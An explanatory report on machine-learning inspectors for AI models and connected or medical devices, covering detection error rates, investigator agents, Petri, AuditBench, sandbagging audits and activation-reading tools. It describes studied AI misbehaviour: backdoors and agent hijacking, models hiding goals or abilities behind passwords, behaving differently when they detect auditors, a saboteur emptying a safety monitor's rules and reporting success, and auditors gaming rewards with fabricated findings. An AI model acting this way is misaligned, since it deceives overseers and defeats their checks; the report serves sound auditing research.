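# AI Systems That Inspect Other AI Systems, and the Monitoring of Connected and Medical Devices

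## What it means for one machine-learning system to inspect another

A machine-learning system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from statistical fitting to data rather than from rules that someone wrote. Most current systems are neural networks. Training adjusts a network's *weights*, which can number in the billions, and the network computes further numbers, its *activations*, each time it processes an input. An engineer can learn almost nothing from reading either set of numbers. The volume of data also makes checking by hand difficult. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, estimated that a site with a few dozen computers could already produce a million log records a day. Engineers therefore give part of the checking to other machine-learning systems. The system that does the checking is the *inspector*, and the model or device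 it examines is the *target*.

Some of the problems an inspector looks for are deliberate. A *backdoor*, or trojan, is behaviour planted in a model that stays dormant until a particular input, the *trigger*, appears. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence community's TrojAI research programme, gives the example of an attacker who poisons a network-security model's training data so that the model later lets through traffic carrying a hidden mark. An attacker can also tamper with a model's input instead of the model itself. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes *agent hijacking*, in which instructions hidden in an email, website or code repository divert an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) into leaking data or running malicious code. On a connected device,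 the corresponding threat is malware, which may let an outsider use a camera or patient monitor while the device continues to do its ordinary job.

Other problems arise without anyone intending them. A model can lose accuracy through *drift*, a change over time in the data it receives or in its own behaviour. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey of safety methods for neural networks, notes that a change of scanning protocol can be enough to make a trained medical-imaging model less reliable. The FDA, the US regulator of medical products, has asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use. Models may also have hidden behaviour that nobody planted. In August 2026 the non-profit lab Transluce reported that leading models act differently depending on who the user appears to be. When the user appeared to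 work for an AI company, the models' answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer and more critical (Krywko, 2026, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer show in their written reasoning that they have recognised the user, which makes the behaviour harder to spot.

Inspecting a model is different from monitoring a device. RUSI (2026), a London defence and security think tank, distinguishes the *model*, which is the trained network, from the *system*, which is the product that includes it. An agent hijack does not change the model's weights and is visible only in the system. A thermostat or an infusion pump may contain no model, in which case only the inspector uses machine learning.

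Inspecting an AI model and monitoring a device involve the same parts: a signal, a baseline and a decision rule. For a language model, the signal might be its activations on a fixed set of prompts, the baseline the activations of models known to be clean, and the rule a limit on how far the two may differ. For an infusion pump, the signal might be the number of bytes it sends each minute, the baseline a month of ordinary operation, and the rule to raise an alarm when the count leaves its usual range. Each part can fail separately. For instance, the problem may leave no trace in the chosen signal, or the baseline may go out of date. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, point out that companies sometimes update a hosted model without telling anyone, so that earlier tests describe only the old version.

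### What the inspector can see

How much an inspector can conclude depends heavily on its access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted entry in the database the assistant searches, an injected prompt, a model update or weak controls on its tools. The company that built the model can test whether the training data was the cause. The firm that deployed it has logs, prompts and records of tool use, and can replay parts of the episode, but it cannot look inside the model. An outside regulator has only the harmful outputs and must infer the cause from them, with much less confidence.

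*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual names for levels of access to a model. The table adds the signals that matter for agents and devices. *Gradients*, in the third row, measure how much an output would change if a weight or an input changed slightly.

| What the inspector sees | Name | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
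| Inputs and outputs | Black-box access | Test questions; trial-and-error searches for inputs that cause failures |
| Some internal quantities, such as the probability of each output | Grey-box access | Searches guided by those quantities |
| Weights, activations and gradients | White-box access | Faster searches that follow the gradients; study of internal mechanisms; further training to bring out dormant abilities |
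| Training data, source code, documentation | Outside-the-box access | Tracing a fault to a dataset or a design decision |
| Prompts, tool calls and other logs | Also grey-box, in forensic usage | Reconstructing how an agent went wrong |
| Network traffic | No settled name | Noticing that a device contacts an unfamiliar server |
| Power use, radio emissions | Side channel | Noticing that a processor is doing unfamiliar work |

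Casper and colleagues use "grey-box" for a partial view of a network's internals, whereas Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it for access to everything around the network but nothing inside it. A claim of grey-box access therefore means little until the auditor lists what they could inspect. Logs are also limited because they hold only what someone chose to store. A model's activations and the full text in its context when it acted usually disappear soon afterwards.

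*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box testing is the minimum an auditor should have, because it works on any kind of model, is easy to repeat and records how the system really behaves. Transluce's finding weakens the last of these claims, since a model that recognises an auditor may behave differently than it would with a customer. Casper and colleagues raise the more basic difficulty that there are far too many possible inputs to try, so the tester has to guess which ones matter. A model with a backdoor therefore looks normal unless the tester happens to try the trigger.

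Third-party access to the most advanced models is nonetheless often limited to queries and remains at the developer's discretion, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Developers have several reasons to limit access, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Deeper access could leak trade secrets (output probabilities alone can let an evaluator work out a model's size and architecture) or expose weaknesses in the model's safeguards, and it takes staff time to arrange. Outside evaluators can also be short of time; two had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies could reduce the security risk by letting evaluators run white-box tools through a controlled interface, without handing over the weights. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician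 who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, doubts that data of any kind is enough. He told Krywko that auditors primarily need access to people.

Buyers also face limits on what they can inspect. An organisation that downloads a model may have all its weights but know nothing about its training data, which is why, as Reese and colleagues explain, TrojAI concentrated on inspecting finished models. A hospital that licenses software for reading stroke scans typically gets a result for each scan but can't examine the network that produced it. Medical hardware often arrives sealed, and a hospital that installed its own security software on it could put the device's approval or warranty at risk. Many sensors and wearables also have too little memory or battery to run such software. Devices like these have to be inspected from outside, through the network or the power line.

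### Classifiers and anomaly detectors

Most inspectors use one of two designs. Both reduce the signal to a single score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

A *classifier* learns from labelled examples of good and bad cases. Its score in effect estimates how closely a new case resembles the bad ones. This works well when future cases resemble the examples, but such examples are hard to get. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, note that reliable labels for malware and network attacks are typically unavailable, so researchers use substitutes such as the labels antivirus programs assign, which do not always agree.

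Classifiers can also learn to detect the wrong thing. Arp and colleagues trained an existing type of Android malware detector on harmless apps from Google's store and malicious apps from Chinese stores, and it caught 96.4% of the malicious apps. When both kinds came from Google's store, it caught 84.6%. The detector had partly learned to tell where an app came from. One of the five features that counted most towards classifying an app as harmless was the web address of Google's store.

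An *anomaly detector* trains only on normal behaviour and flags departures from it. One common version is the autoencoder, a network that compresses each input into a short code and tries to rebuild the input from that code. After training on normal data, it rebuilds normal inputs accurately and unfamiliar ones badly, so the rebuilding error can serve as an anomaly score. Another version compares whole batches of data. Houben and colleagues describe "observers" that run alongside a black-box model and warn when its recent inputs or outputs, taken together, differ too much from those seen in training.

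Anomaly detection can catch attacks that nobody has seen before. Detectors that depend on known attacks do badly at this. Axelsson reports that in a US military evaluation of intrusion detectors built on hand-written attack patterns, detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the systems. A classifier trained on known attacks can fail in the same way. However, anomaly detectors raise false alarms because plenty of unusual behaviour is harmless. A software update or a new ward schedule can look as strange as an intrusion. These detectors also depend on a baseline of normal behaviour, and an attacker who is already present during training, or who changes behaviour slowly enough, can make the attack part of that baseline.

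The choice between a classifier and an anomaly detector often depends on the available data. A classifier suits backdoor detection because researchers can make their own labelled examples by planting backdoors in as many models as they need. A hospital has months of ordinary device traffic but may have no recorded attacks, which favours an anomaly detector.

### Measuring an inspector's errors

An inspector can miss a real problem or flag a harmless case. The *true-positive rate* (TPR), also known as recall or the detection rate, is the share of real problems that the inspector flags. The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Axelsson illustrates the difference with a rule that classifies everything with a large red nose as a clown. The rule finds all the clowns, but it also flags Rudolph the reindeer, which is a false positive.

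Lowering the threshold catches more real problems but also flags more harmless cases. Plotting the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold gives the ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic"), and the area under it is the *AUC*. An AUC of 1 means that some threshold separates good from bad perfectly, and random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen real problem gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case. It is useful for comparing two inspectors, but it summarizes performance across all thresholds, and a user has to pick one.

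Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor measure of a detector when problems are rare. In the Android experiment, accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, while recall fell by almost 12 percentage points. Since 10,000 of the 11,000 apps were harmless, a detector that never flagged anything would have been 91% accurate.

The person who has to respond to an alarm wants to know something else again: how likely is it to be real? That is *precision*, the share of flagged cases that are real problems. It depends on the TPR and FPR and also on the *base rate* p, the share of all cases that are real problems. Suppose an inspector examines N cases. Of these, N × p are real problems, and it flags N × p × TPR of them. The other N × (1 − p) are harmless, and it flags N × (1 − p) × FPR of those. Dividing the real alarms by all alarms cancels N:

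precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

If an inspector has a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 1%, and 1 case in 10,000 is a real problem, then a million cases include 100 real problems, of which it flags 99. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless cases. Its precision is 99 / 10,098, or 0.98%, so only about 1 alarm in 100 is real. Axelsson works through the same figures for a medical test and says the result surprised him. Overlooking how the rarity of real problems lowers precision is the *base-rate fallacy*.

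The formula also shows that precision in this example depends much more on the FPR than on the TPR. Raising the TPR from 99% to 100% lifts precision only from 0.98% to 0.99%. For half the alarms to be real, the FPR would have to fall about a hundredfold, to roughly 1 in 10,000. Axelsson assumed two intrusions a day among 100,000 events in his example of a small computer site. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need an FPR of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be. The anomaly detectors with published results at the time missed his target of 1 in 100,000 by a factor of ten or more.

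Researchers have known about the base-rate fallacy for a quarter of a century and still commit it. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, complains that the field lacks a clear idea of how low a "low" false-alarm rate must be. More than half of the 30 leading security papers that Arp and colleagues reviewed relied at least partly on unsuitable performance measures. The choice of test set can hide the problem completely. The inspector in the worked example has a precision of 99% when half the test cases are bad, but the same inspector's precision can fall below 1% in the field if bad cases are rare enough there.

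Researchers disagree about how to handle the false alarms. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious computer commands that produced far more false positives than expected. It reports using human analysts to review them, because tuning the detector to raise fewer alarms risked missing real attacks. But Axelsson, drawing on studies of operators in power stations and factories, thought most people would stop trusting an alarm system well before half its alarms were false.

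A low-precision alarm still carries information. In the worked example, it raises the probability of a real problem from 0.01% to about 1%, which may justify a slower and more expensive check of only the flagged cases. If that check has the same error rates as the first inspector and their mistakes are unrelated, about half of the cases that both flag are real problems. Two inspectors that share training data or a design may well make the same mistakes, in which case the second check helps less.

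## Language models that question other models

One language model can inspect another by talking to it. An *investigator agent* is a language model that receives a target model, a set of tools and a limit on time or text. It asks the target open questions, writes down hypotheses about what might be wrong with it, and sets up conversations to test each hypothesis. When it reaches the limit, it reports its conclusions. Its tools may be only a chat window, or they may include access to the target's activations.

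In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published results for three agents of this kind. It built them because audits took up a great deal of researchers' time and it was hard to know what an audit had missed. The usual way to check is an *auditing game*, in which one team trains a model to have a known problem and another team looks for it. People can play a given game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an agent can start afresh repeatedly.

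The first agent, the investigator, played a game that Anthropic had previously set for teams of human researchers. The target had a hidden goal and had been trained against revealing it. A single agent found the goal 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their first hypothesis, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Success depended heavily on two tools, one for reading the target's internals and one for searching its training data.

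The second agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher names, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third holds hundreds of conversations in parallel without being told what to look for. It found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours, but it also produced many transcripts that were only potentially worrying, and a person had to read them. Anthropic cautions that it developed and tested the investigator on the same game, so the 42% may not carry over to other targets.

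### Petri

Anthropic released Petri, a free tool for similar work that uses three models, in October 2025. A researcher writes a *seed instruction*, a short description of a situation to explore. The *auditor* model uses this to hold a conversation with the *target*, the model being tested. The auditor plays the user, writes the target's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and makes up the results of any tools the target calls. If an approach is unproductive, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another. A *judge* model then scores the transcript. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool's current documentation, lists more than 170 ready-made seeds, conversations of up to 30 turns, and 38 scoring scales, including one for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy).

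Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has used it to study whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that the results look less like one company judging its competitors.

The tool is good at finding behaviour that few people would think to test for. In a pilot on 14 models, Anthropic placed targets in fictional companies and left evidence of wrongdoing in their files. Some targets tried to report it to outsiders. A few did so even when the "wrongdoing" was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy, which suggests that they were following a familiar story more than weighing harm.

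Petri's scores are harder to interpret, partly because many targets recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) addresses this with more realistic seeds and a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for rewriting. Together they cut the rate of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%, counting only cases where a model put its suspicion into words. The changes also led several targets to take fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that some targets had overlooked the bait, which was now less obvious.

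Small changes in what the auditor knows can affect scores more than differences between targets do. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, ran Petri on coding agents and measured *reward hacking*, defined here as using illegitimate workarounds on impossible coding tasks. When they gave the auditor a real codebase for inspiration, the average score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 on a ten-point scale for one pairing of auditor and target, and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another. When they gave it records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark, scores rose for all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. The abstract of the benchmark's paper alone produced most of that rise, so the auditor apparently learned more from the idea behind the test than from the target's record. Neither resource consistently affected scores for the other two behaviours studied. A Petri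 score is therefore of little use unless compared with another score from the same auditor, seeds and settings.

Averaging scores can also hide sabotage. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two benign ones. When asked to fix a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur emptied the monitor's detection rules and reported the problem solved. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts, but its summary reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. A human auditor who read the highest-scoring transcripts classified all five models correctly within two hours. The judge had nearly always flagged sabotage in individual transcripts, but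 these cases were obscured by thousands of others, many of which showed milder, erratic misbehaviour. The failure was partly due to the baseline, because the benign models were erratic too. The saboteurs' scores alone would have exposed them if compared with those of the ordinary, better-behaved Sonnet 4.5.

### AuditBench

Anthropic's early agents investigated only a handful of models, too few to show which tools help an investigator. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, *AuditBench*, by training copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost every reply. Others appear only in certain settings. For example, one model gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally, and another leans towards Russia's interests when discussing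 policy.

The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. In *transcript distillation*, the model trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, it trained on 40,000 invented documents that described the assistant as having the behaviour. Many of the resulting models stated their behaviour when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the document-trained models did so on about 51% of test prompts and the transcript-trained models on about 9%.

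A model that confesses is easy to catch, so a second round of training taught the models not to confess. This training also took two forms. The weaker form used only good examples, which were replies from which a language model had removed the confession. The stronger form, known as KTO, also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two ways of suppressing confessions gives 56 models.

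The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, and in most settings it had one further tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it had to submit ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if another language model judged any of the ten to be right. Each setting had 896 runs, 16 on each of the 56 models. The table shows the overall success rate for nine of the 13 settings.

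| Tool added to plain chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, operated by the agent | Writes the start of the target's reply; has the target write the user's message; has it continue raw text | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion with a helper model | The helper writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and collects the results | 58.0% |
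| User sampling with a helper model | As above | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | As above | 51.6% |
| Petri transcripts | Supplies the 50 most striking of about 318 Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Shifts the target's activations towards those of honest answers | 22.3% |

Text completion did not improve the agent's success rate when the agent wrote its own prompts, but raised it by more than 20 points when a second model, the helper, wrote them in bulk. User sampling, in which the target is made to write the user's side of a conversation, worked especially well with a helper on the model that favours Anthropic researchers. The target produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the target treated staff of different AI companies. The agent identified the behaviour this way in 29 of 32 runs against the models with the weaker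 suppression training, but rarely did so with plain chat.

However, the 58.0% figure averages over targets of very different difficulty. Text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of document-trained models, but in only about 31% on the transcript-trained half. The document-trained models had learned their behaviour from raw text, so asking them to continue raw text may simply bring back some of what they learned. On the hardest group, the transcript-trained models with the stronger suppression training, nine of the twelve tools did worse than plain chat, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

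The five tools that use the target's internals followed the same pattern. They were honesty steering, a second kind of steering, two methods for decoding activations, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. On the easiest group, document-trained models with the weaker suppression training, the tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. On both groups with the stronger suppression training, they lowered it by between three and four percentage points.

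The benchmark's first release also had faulty training data. On average, 11.2% of the KTO training pairs rewarded the model for writing the user's next message instead of its own. After an automated scan of more than 11,000 investigation logs exposed the problem, the researchers retrained the affected models and reran the experiments. The investigator's figures given here are the corrected ones.

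### Why evidence does not always reach the report

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator. They ran each tool on a fixed set of prompts and asked a language model whether the output pointed to the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test gave the investigator little or no help. The researchers call this mismatch the *tool-to-agent gap*.

This is partly because agents underused their tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. Agents with prefilling often started the target's reply with words it would probably have produced anyway, which defeats the purpose of prefilling. A helper model avoids this by doing the repetitive work itself.

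Other tools drew the agent away from methods that were working. Honesty steering often made targets admit to faults they did not have, and agents used their budget investigating these false admissions. Agents with Petri transcripts questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with plain chat. Half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from the transcripts, such as whether the target wanted to preserve itself, a behaviour that no model in the benchmark had. Petri did help with some targets, raising detection of a model that gives in to mistaken users from 17 of 64 runs to 41, but it cut detection of a model with strong views on animal welfare from 60 to 37. Its standard seeds mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, so the 30.9% mainly reflects how poorly those seeds fitted these 14 behaviours.

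Agents also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One target cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. A tool that decodes its activations found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to a direct hint, but agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model growing increasingly enthusiastic during conversations, and agents mistook this for sycophancy. Recognising evidence for a known behaviour is much easier than thinking of the behaviour in the first place, and testing a tool on its own measures only the easier task. Anthropic's investigator had a related weakness in 2025, when it stuck with early hypotheses too readily.

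### Models that hide what they can do

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests that an auditor may need to see inside the target, whereas AuditBench might suggest that a good supply of prompts is enough. The study looked at *sandbagging*, in which a model performs below its real ability during a test. This matters because developers and governments use tests of dangerous abilities to decide what safeguards a model needs.

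A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to say which were sandbagging. The blue team's three or four members used AI tools to read transcripts but made the judgements themselves. Two of the models were sandbagging. Cedar, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, imitated a model about a ninth of its size on most tests unless the prompt began with a secret password. Oak underperformed only on computer-hacking exercises, and stopped doing so when the indentation of the text describing its tools changed. The other three were harmless, but to attract suspicion the red team had made one use too many double negatives and another switch languages mid-thought.

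In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations, but could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and recommended deploying only Cedar. Cedar's mistakes looked just like those of a weaker model because the red team had trained it on a weaker model's outputs. Prompts meant to bring out hidden ability helped some harmless models more than they helped Cedar.

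There were also false alarms. An AI agent read the transcripts of one harmless model and flagged its accuracy of 49.9% as suspicious, as though the model had aimed for an unremarkable score. Another harmless model, Yew, was a copy of the blue team's small trusted reference model, padded with layers that did nothing. Because Yew looked larger, the blue team expected it to perform better and put the probability that it was sandbagging at 95%.

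One white-box method did point to Cedar. The blue team had trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell honest statements from dishonest ones. The probes' scores were clearly higher on Cedar across many tests, but the double negatives also raised the scores, and the team did not trust the probes enough to act on the results.

For the second phase, the blue team got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It repeatedly trained the target model on a single correct solution to a test question, written by a stronger model, and measured how far the target's score on the whole test rose. A model that lacks an ability should gain little from one example, but a model that is hiding the ability may recover all of it. Cedar's scores jumped, and the team raised its estimate that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The team also dropped its suspicion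 of one harmless model, but it wrongly lowered its estimate for Oak and ran out of time before it could apply the method to the hacking exercises. It finished with two correct out of five. When the researchers later applied the method to those exercises, Oak's score on them rose by about 35 percentage points.

Training on one example restored full performance in both sandbagging models on every test where they had been holding back. It was less reliable for detecting sandbagging, because harmless models sometimes improved too, and one gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a summary of the study, therefore treats removing sandbagging as a more achievable aim than detecting it. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do could train every model this way without working out which ones were sandbagging.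 The evaluator would need the right to train the models, which outside testers often lack, and tasks for which someone can write a correct answer.

### Why the two studies differ

The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest because they tested different things. Every AuditBench model has a behaviour to find, and the investigator gets ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones, so its success rate resembles a true-positive rate reported without a false-positive rate. The 14 behaviours include flattery and deference to users, so guessing ten common faults would probably score some hits without any investigation. The UK blue team had to clear innocent models as well as identify guilty ones, and some of the innocent models were built to look suspicious. If AuditBench had included unmodified models and penalised false accusations, its success rates would be less encouraging.

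The hidden behaviours also show up differently in a model's replies. If a model flatters users or favours one country, an auditor who asks about the right topic can see it happen. A model that sandbags well gives wrong answers, but weak models do too, so no single reply need look odd. To find evidence of sandbagging, an auditor has to compare the model's answers with what it could have done. Training the model gives the auditor a direct way to make that comparison, which prompting does not.

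The auditors in the UK game also faced harder targets than those in AuditBench. AuditBench's second round of training teaches models to deny their behaviour, but they go on displaying it. The UK red team chose its models and tests to defeat a particular group of auditors, and it could train against the black-box methods it expected them to use. Taylor and colleagues compare this to a developer who sets out to deceive evaluators, and say that sandbagging that arises by accident may be easier to catch. Black-box tools also lost almost all their advantage on AuditBench's harder targets, the transcript-trained models with the stronger suppression training, where the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%. Neither study gives much support for relying on black-box questioning against a model that someone has carefully trained to withstand it.

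Further training was not among the tools in AuditBench, so its ranking says nothing about the method that did best in the UK game. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, have since tried a form of it on seven AuditBench models. The auditor picks a suspected behaviour, collects blatant examples of it, and trains the target on them while allowing only a small share of the trainable weights to change. The idea is that a model which already has the behaviour needs only a slight adjustment to show it openly, while a model without it has to learn it from nothing. The measure is a ratio:

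recovered elicitability = behaviour score after training a fraction of the weights / behaviour score after training all of them

A ratio near 1 means that the small adjustment was enough for the model to learn the behaviour. The fraction of weights allowed to change matters, because with too few no model learns anything and with too many every model learns the behaviour. The seven AuditBench models were easiest to distinguish from an unmodified model when 10% to 20% of the trainable weights could change. The training examples only had to be on a related topic. For example, the test for a bias against AI regulation used replies that dismissed a company's internal safety checks.

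The method also worked on a fault that nobody had planted. The open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code, but an earlier team needed a large automated search to find prompts that triggered this. With 5% of the trainable weights free to change, the ratio was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which the search had found.

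Kane and colleagues reduce the problem of harmless models that improve with training by always comparing the target with a control, either a similar model or an unrelated behaviour. But the auditor still has to suspect the right behaviour before testing, which AuditBench's investigators often failed to do. The seven models also already differed clearly from the unmodified model, and nobody has yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

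### Training the auditor

AuditBench's investigator was a general-purpose model working from instructions. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained a model specifically to investigate a target. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens the behavior that earned high rewards. The model they trained was again Claude Haiku 4.5.

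Rosu and Wang first rewarded the auditor using Petri's score for how concerning a transcript looked, with ordinary commercial models as the targets. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings, often by pressing the target for a confession. For the second reward, they planted a behaviour in each target's system prompt and gave the auditor a pass or fail. The auditor then questioned targets aggressively and manipulatively, and its reports stated conclusions it had not established. Both rewards scored each investigation on its own, and the auditor found ways to earn them without investigating better.

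The researchers then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target in the same scenario and reward the better one. This comparison is harder to game, but to keep false alarms low, the auditor also had to train on targets with nothing wrong with them, which made up half of the training in the best version. The auditor moved away from extracting confessions and towards controlled experiments, in which it varied the framing of a question and compared the answers.

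After three passes through the training material, Haiku 4.5 scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger Anthropic model without this training. Haiku 4.5 scored 99.6 for avoiding false positives. The realism of its scenarios rose from 4.6 to 14.0, about the same as Opus 4.6's 13.1, although the training did not reward realism separately. The two models were about equal on the composite of these measures.

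A behaviour set by a system prompt is probably easier to bring out than one trained into the weights. Rosu and Wang report that the auditor's skill still carried over to AuditBench's models, where the behaviour is in the weights. AuditBench's ranking of tools came from a Haiku 4.5 that had not been trained for auditing and often ignored or misread the information it had, so a trained auditor might get more out of the tools that did badly there.

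## Models that put another model's activations into words

Activation oracles, which put another model's activations into words, gave AuditBench's investigator little help. Researchers want such tools because older ones can be used only for narrow questions. A probe, for example, scores only a property that someone chose in advance, so an auditor who does not yet know what to look for would learn more from a description in words.

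A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces an *activation vector*, a list of several thousand numbers, for every token. These vectors can contain information that never appears in the model's output, and the methods in this section are attempts to turn that information into English.

### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to accept another model's activation vectors as part of a prompt. Each oracle is a copy of the target model with a *LoRA adapter*, a small set of extra weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed. Suppose an auditor has collected three vectors from layer 18 of a target that was reading a film review. The oracle's prompt gives the layer number, then three question marks as placeholders, then a question such as whether the sentiment is positive.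 Just after the oracle's second layer, the software adds one of the target's vectors at each placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own vector at the placeholder, v is the target's vector, and ‖ ‖ is a vector's length. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so that vectors from any layer have a size the oracle can handle. An earlier method replaced h with v. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this replacement at the same layer, the vectors at the placeholders grew about 100,000-fold.

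The training data consisted of about a million examples of three kinds. In 600,000 of them, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the stretch of text that produced the activations. Another 336,000 were yes-or-no questions about a text, for instance whether a statement was true or a sentence was in the present tense. The remaining 64,000 were questions about instructions in the target's system prompt, such as what tone to adopt. Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion weights and 90 for one with 70 billion.

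The oracle's training activations all came from ordinary models, but the main tests used models fine-tuned, or trained further, to hide something. In one test, based on the party game Taboo, 20 copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B had each learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The researchers demanded the word, and the target model gave a harmless reply. They then passed the target's activations to the oracle with the question "What is the secret word in this text?" For a model hiding the word "tree", the oracle described the game and named the word. Across the 20 models, the oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method.

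An oracle can also read the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and those of the original. When both models were given a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the oracle could identify from this difference that the fine-tuned model had been trained on risky financial advice. An auditing agent using the oracle did about as well on this task as one using an earlier method that needed tuning for each model.

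However, models built for tests may be unusually easy to read. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, found that an oracle could detect a very slight push towards talking like a pirate before it showed in the target's text. They suggest that narrow fine-tuning may add a similar constant push to a model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues tried to limit this effect by making 90% of the Taboo models' training data ordinary chat, but acknowledge that real training changes a model in many more ways at once.

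### Natural language autoencoders

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, and an auditor's question can itself suggest an answer. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that needs no questions. It uses two further copies of the target model. The *verbalizer* receives an activation vector h and writes an explanation z of up to about 500 tokens. The *reconstructor* receives only that text and tries to rebuild the vector. Training adjusts both to reduce the average squared error:

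L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

AR(z) is the vector that the reconstructor produces from the explanation. Because a raw error is hard to interpret, the researchers report the *fraction of variance explained*:

FVE = 1 − L / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

The symbol h̄ stands for the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing this average, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect.

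The reconstructor can learn directly from its errors, since the correct vector is known. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with higher rewards for explanations that lead to better reconstructions. This objective doesn't require readable English, and in some early runs the text became garbled while FVE rose. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 described what a model might be "thinking about" at a given point in a passage. They also penalised the verbalizer for straying too far from its starting point. Training on the summaries alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

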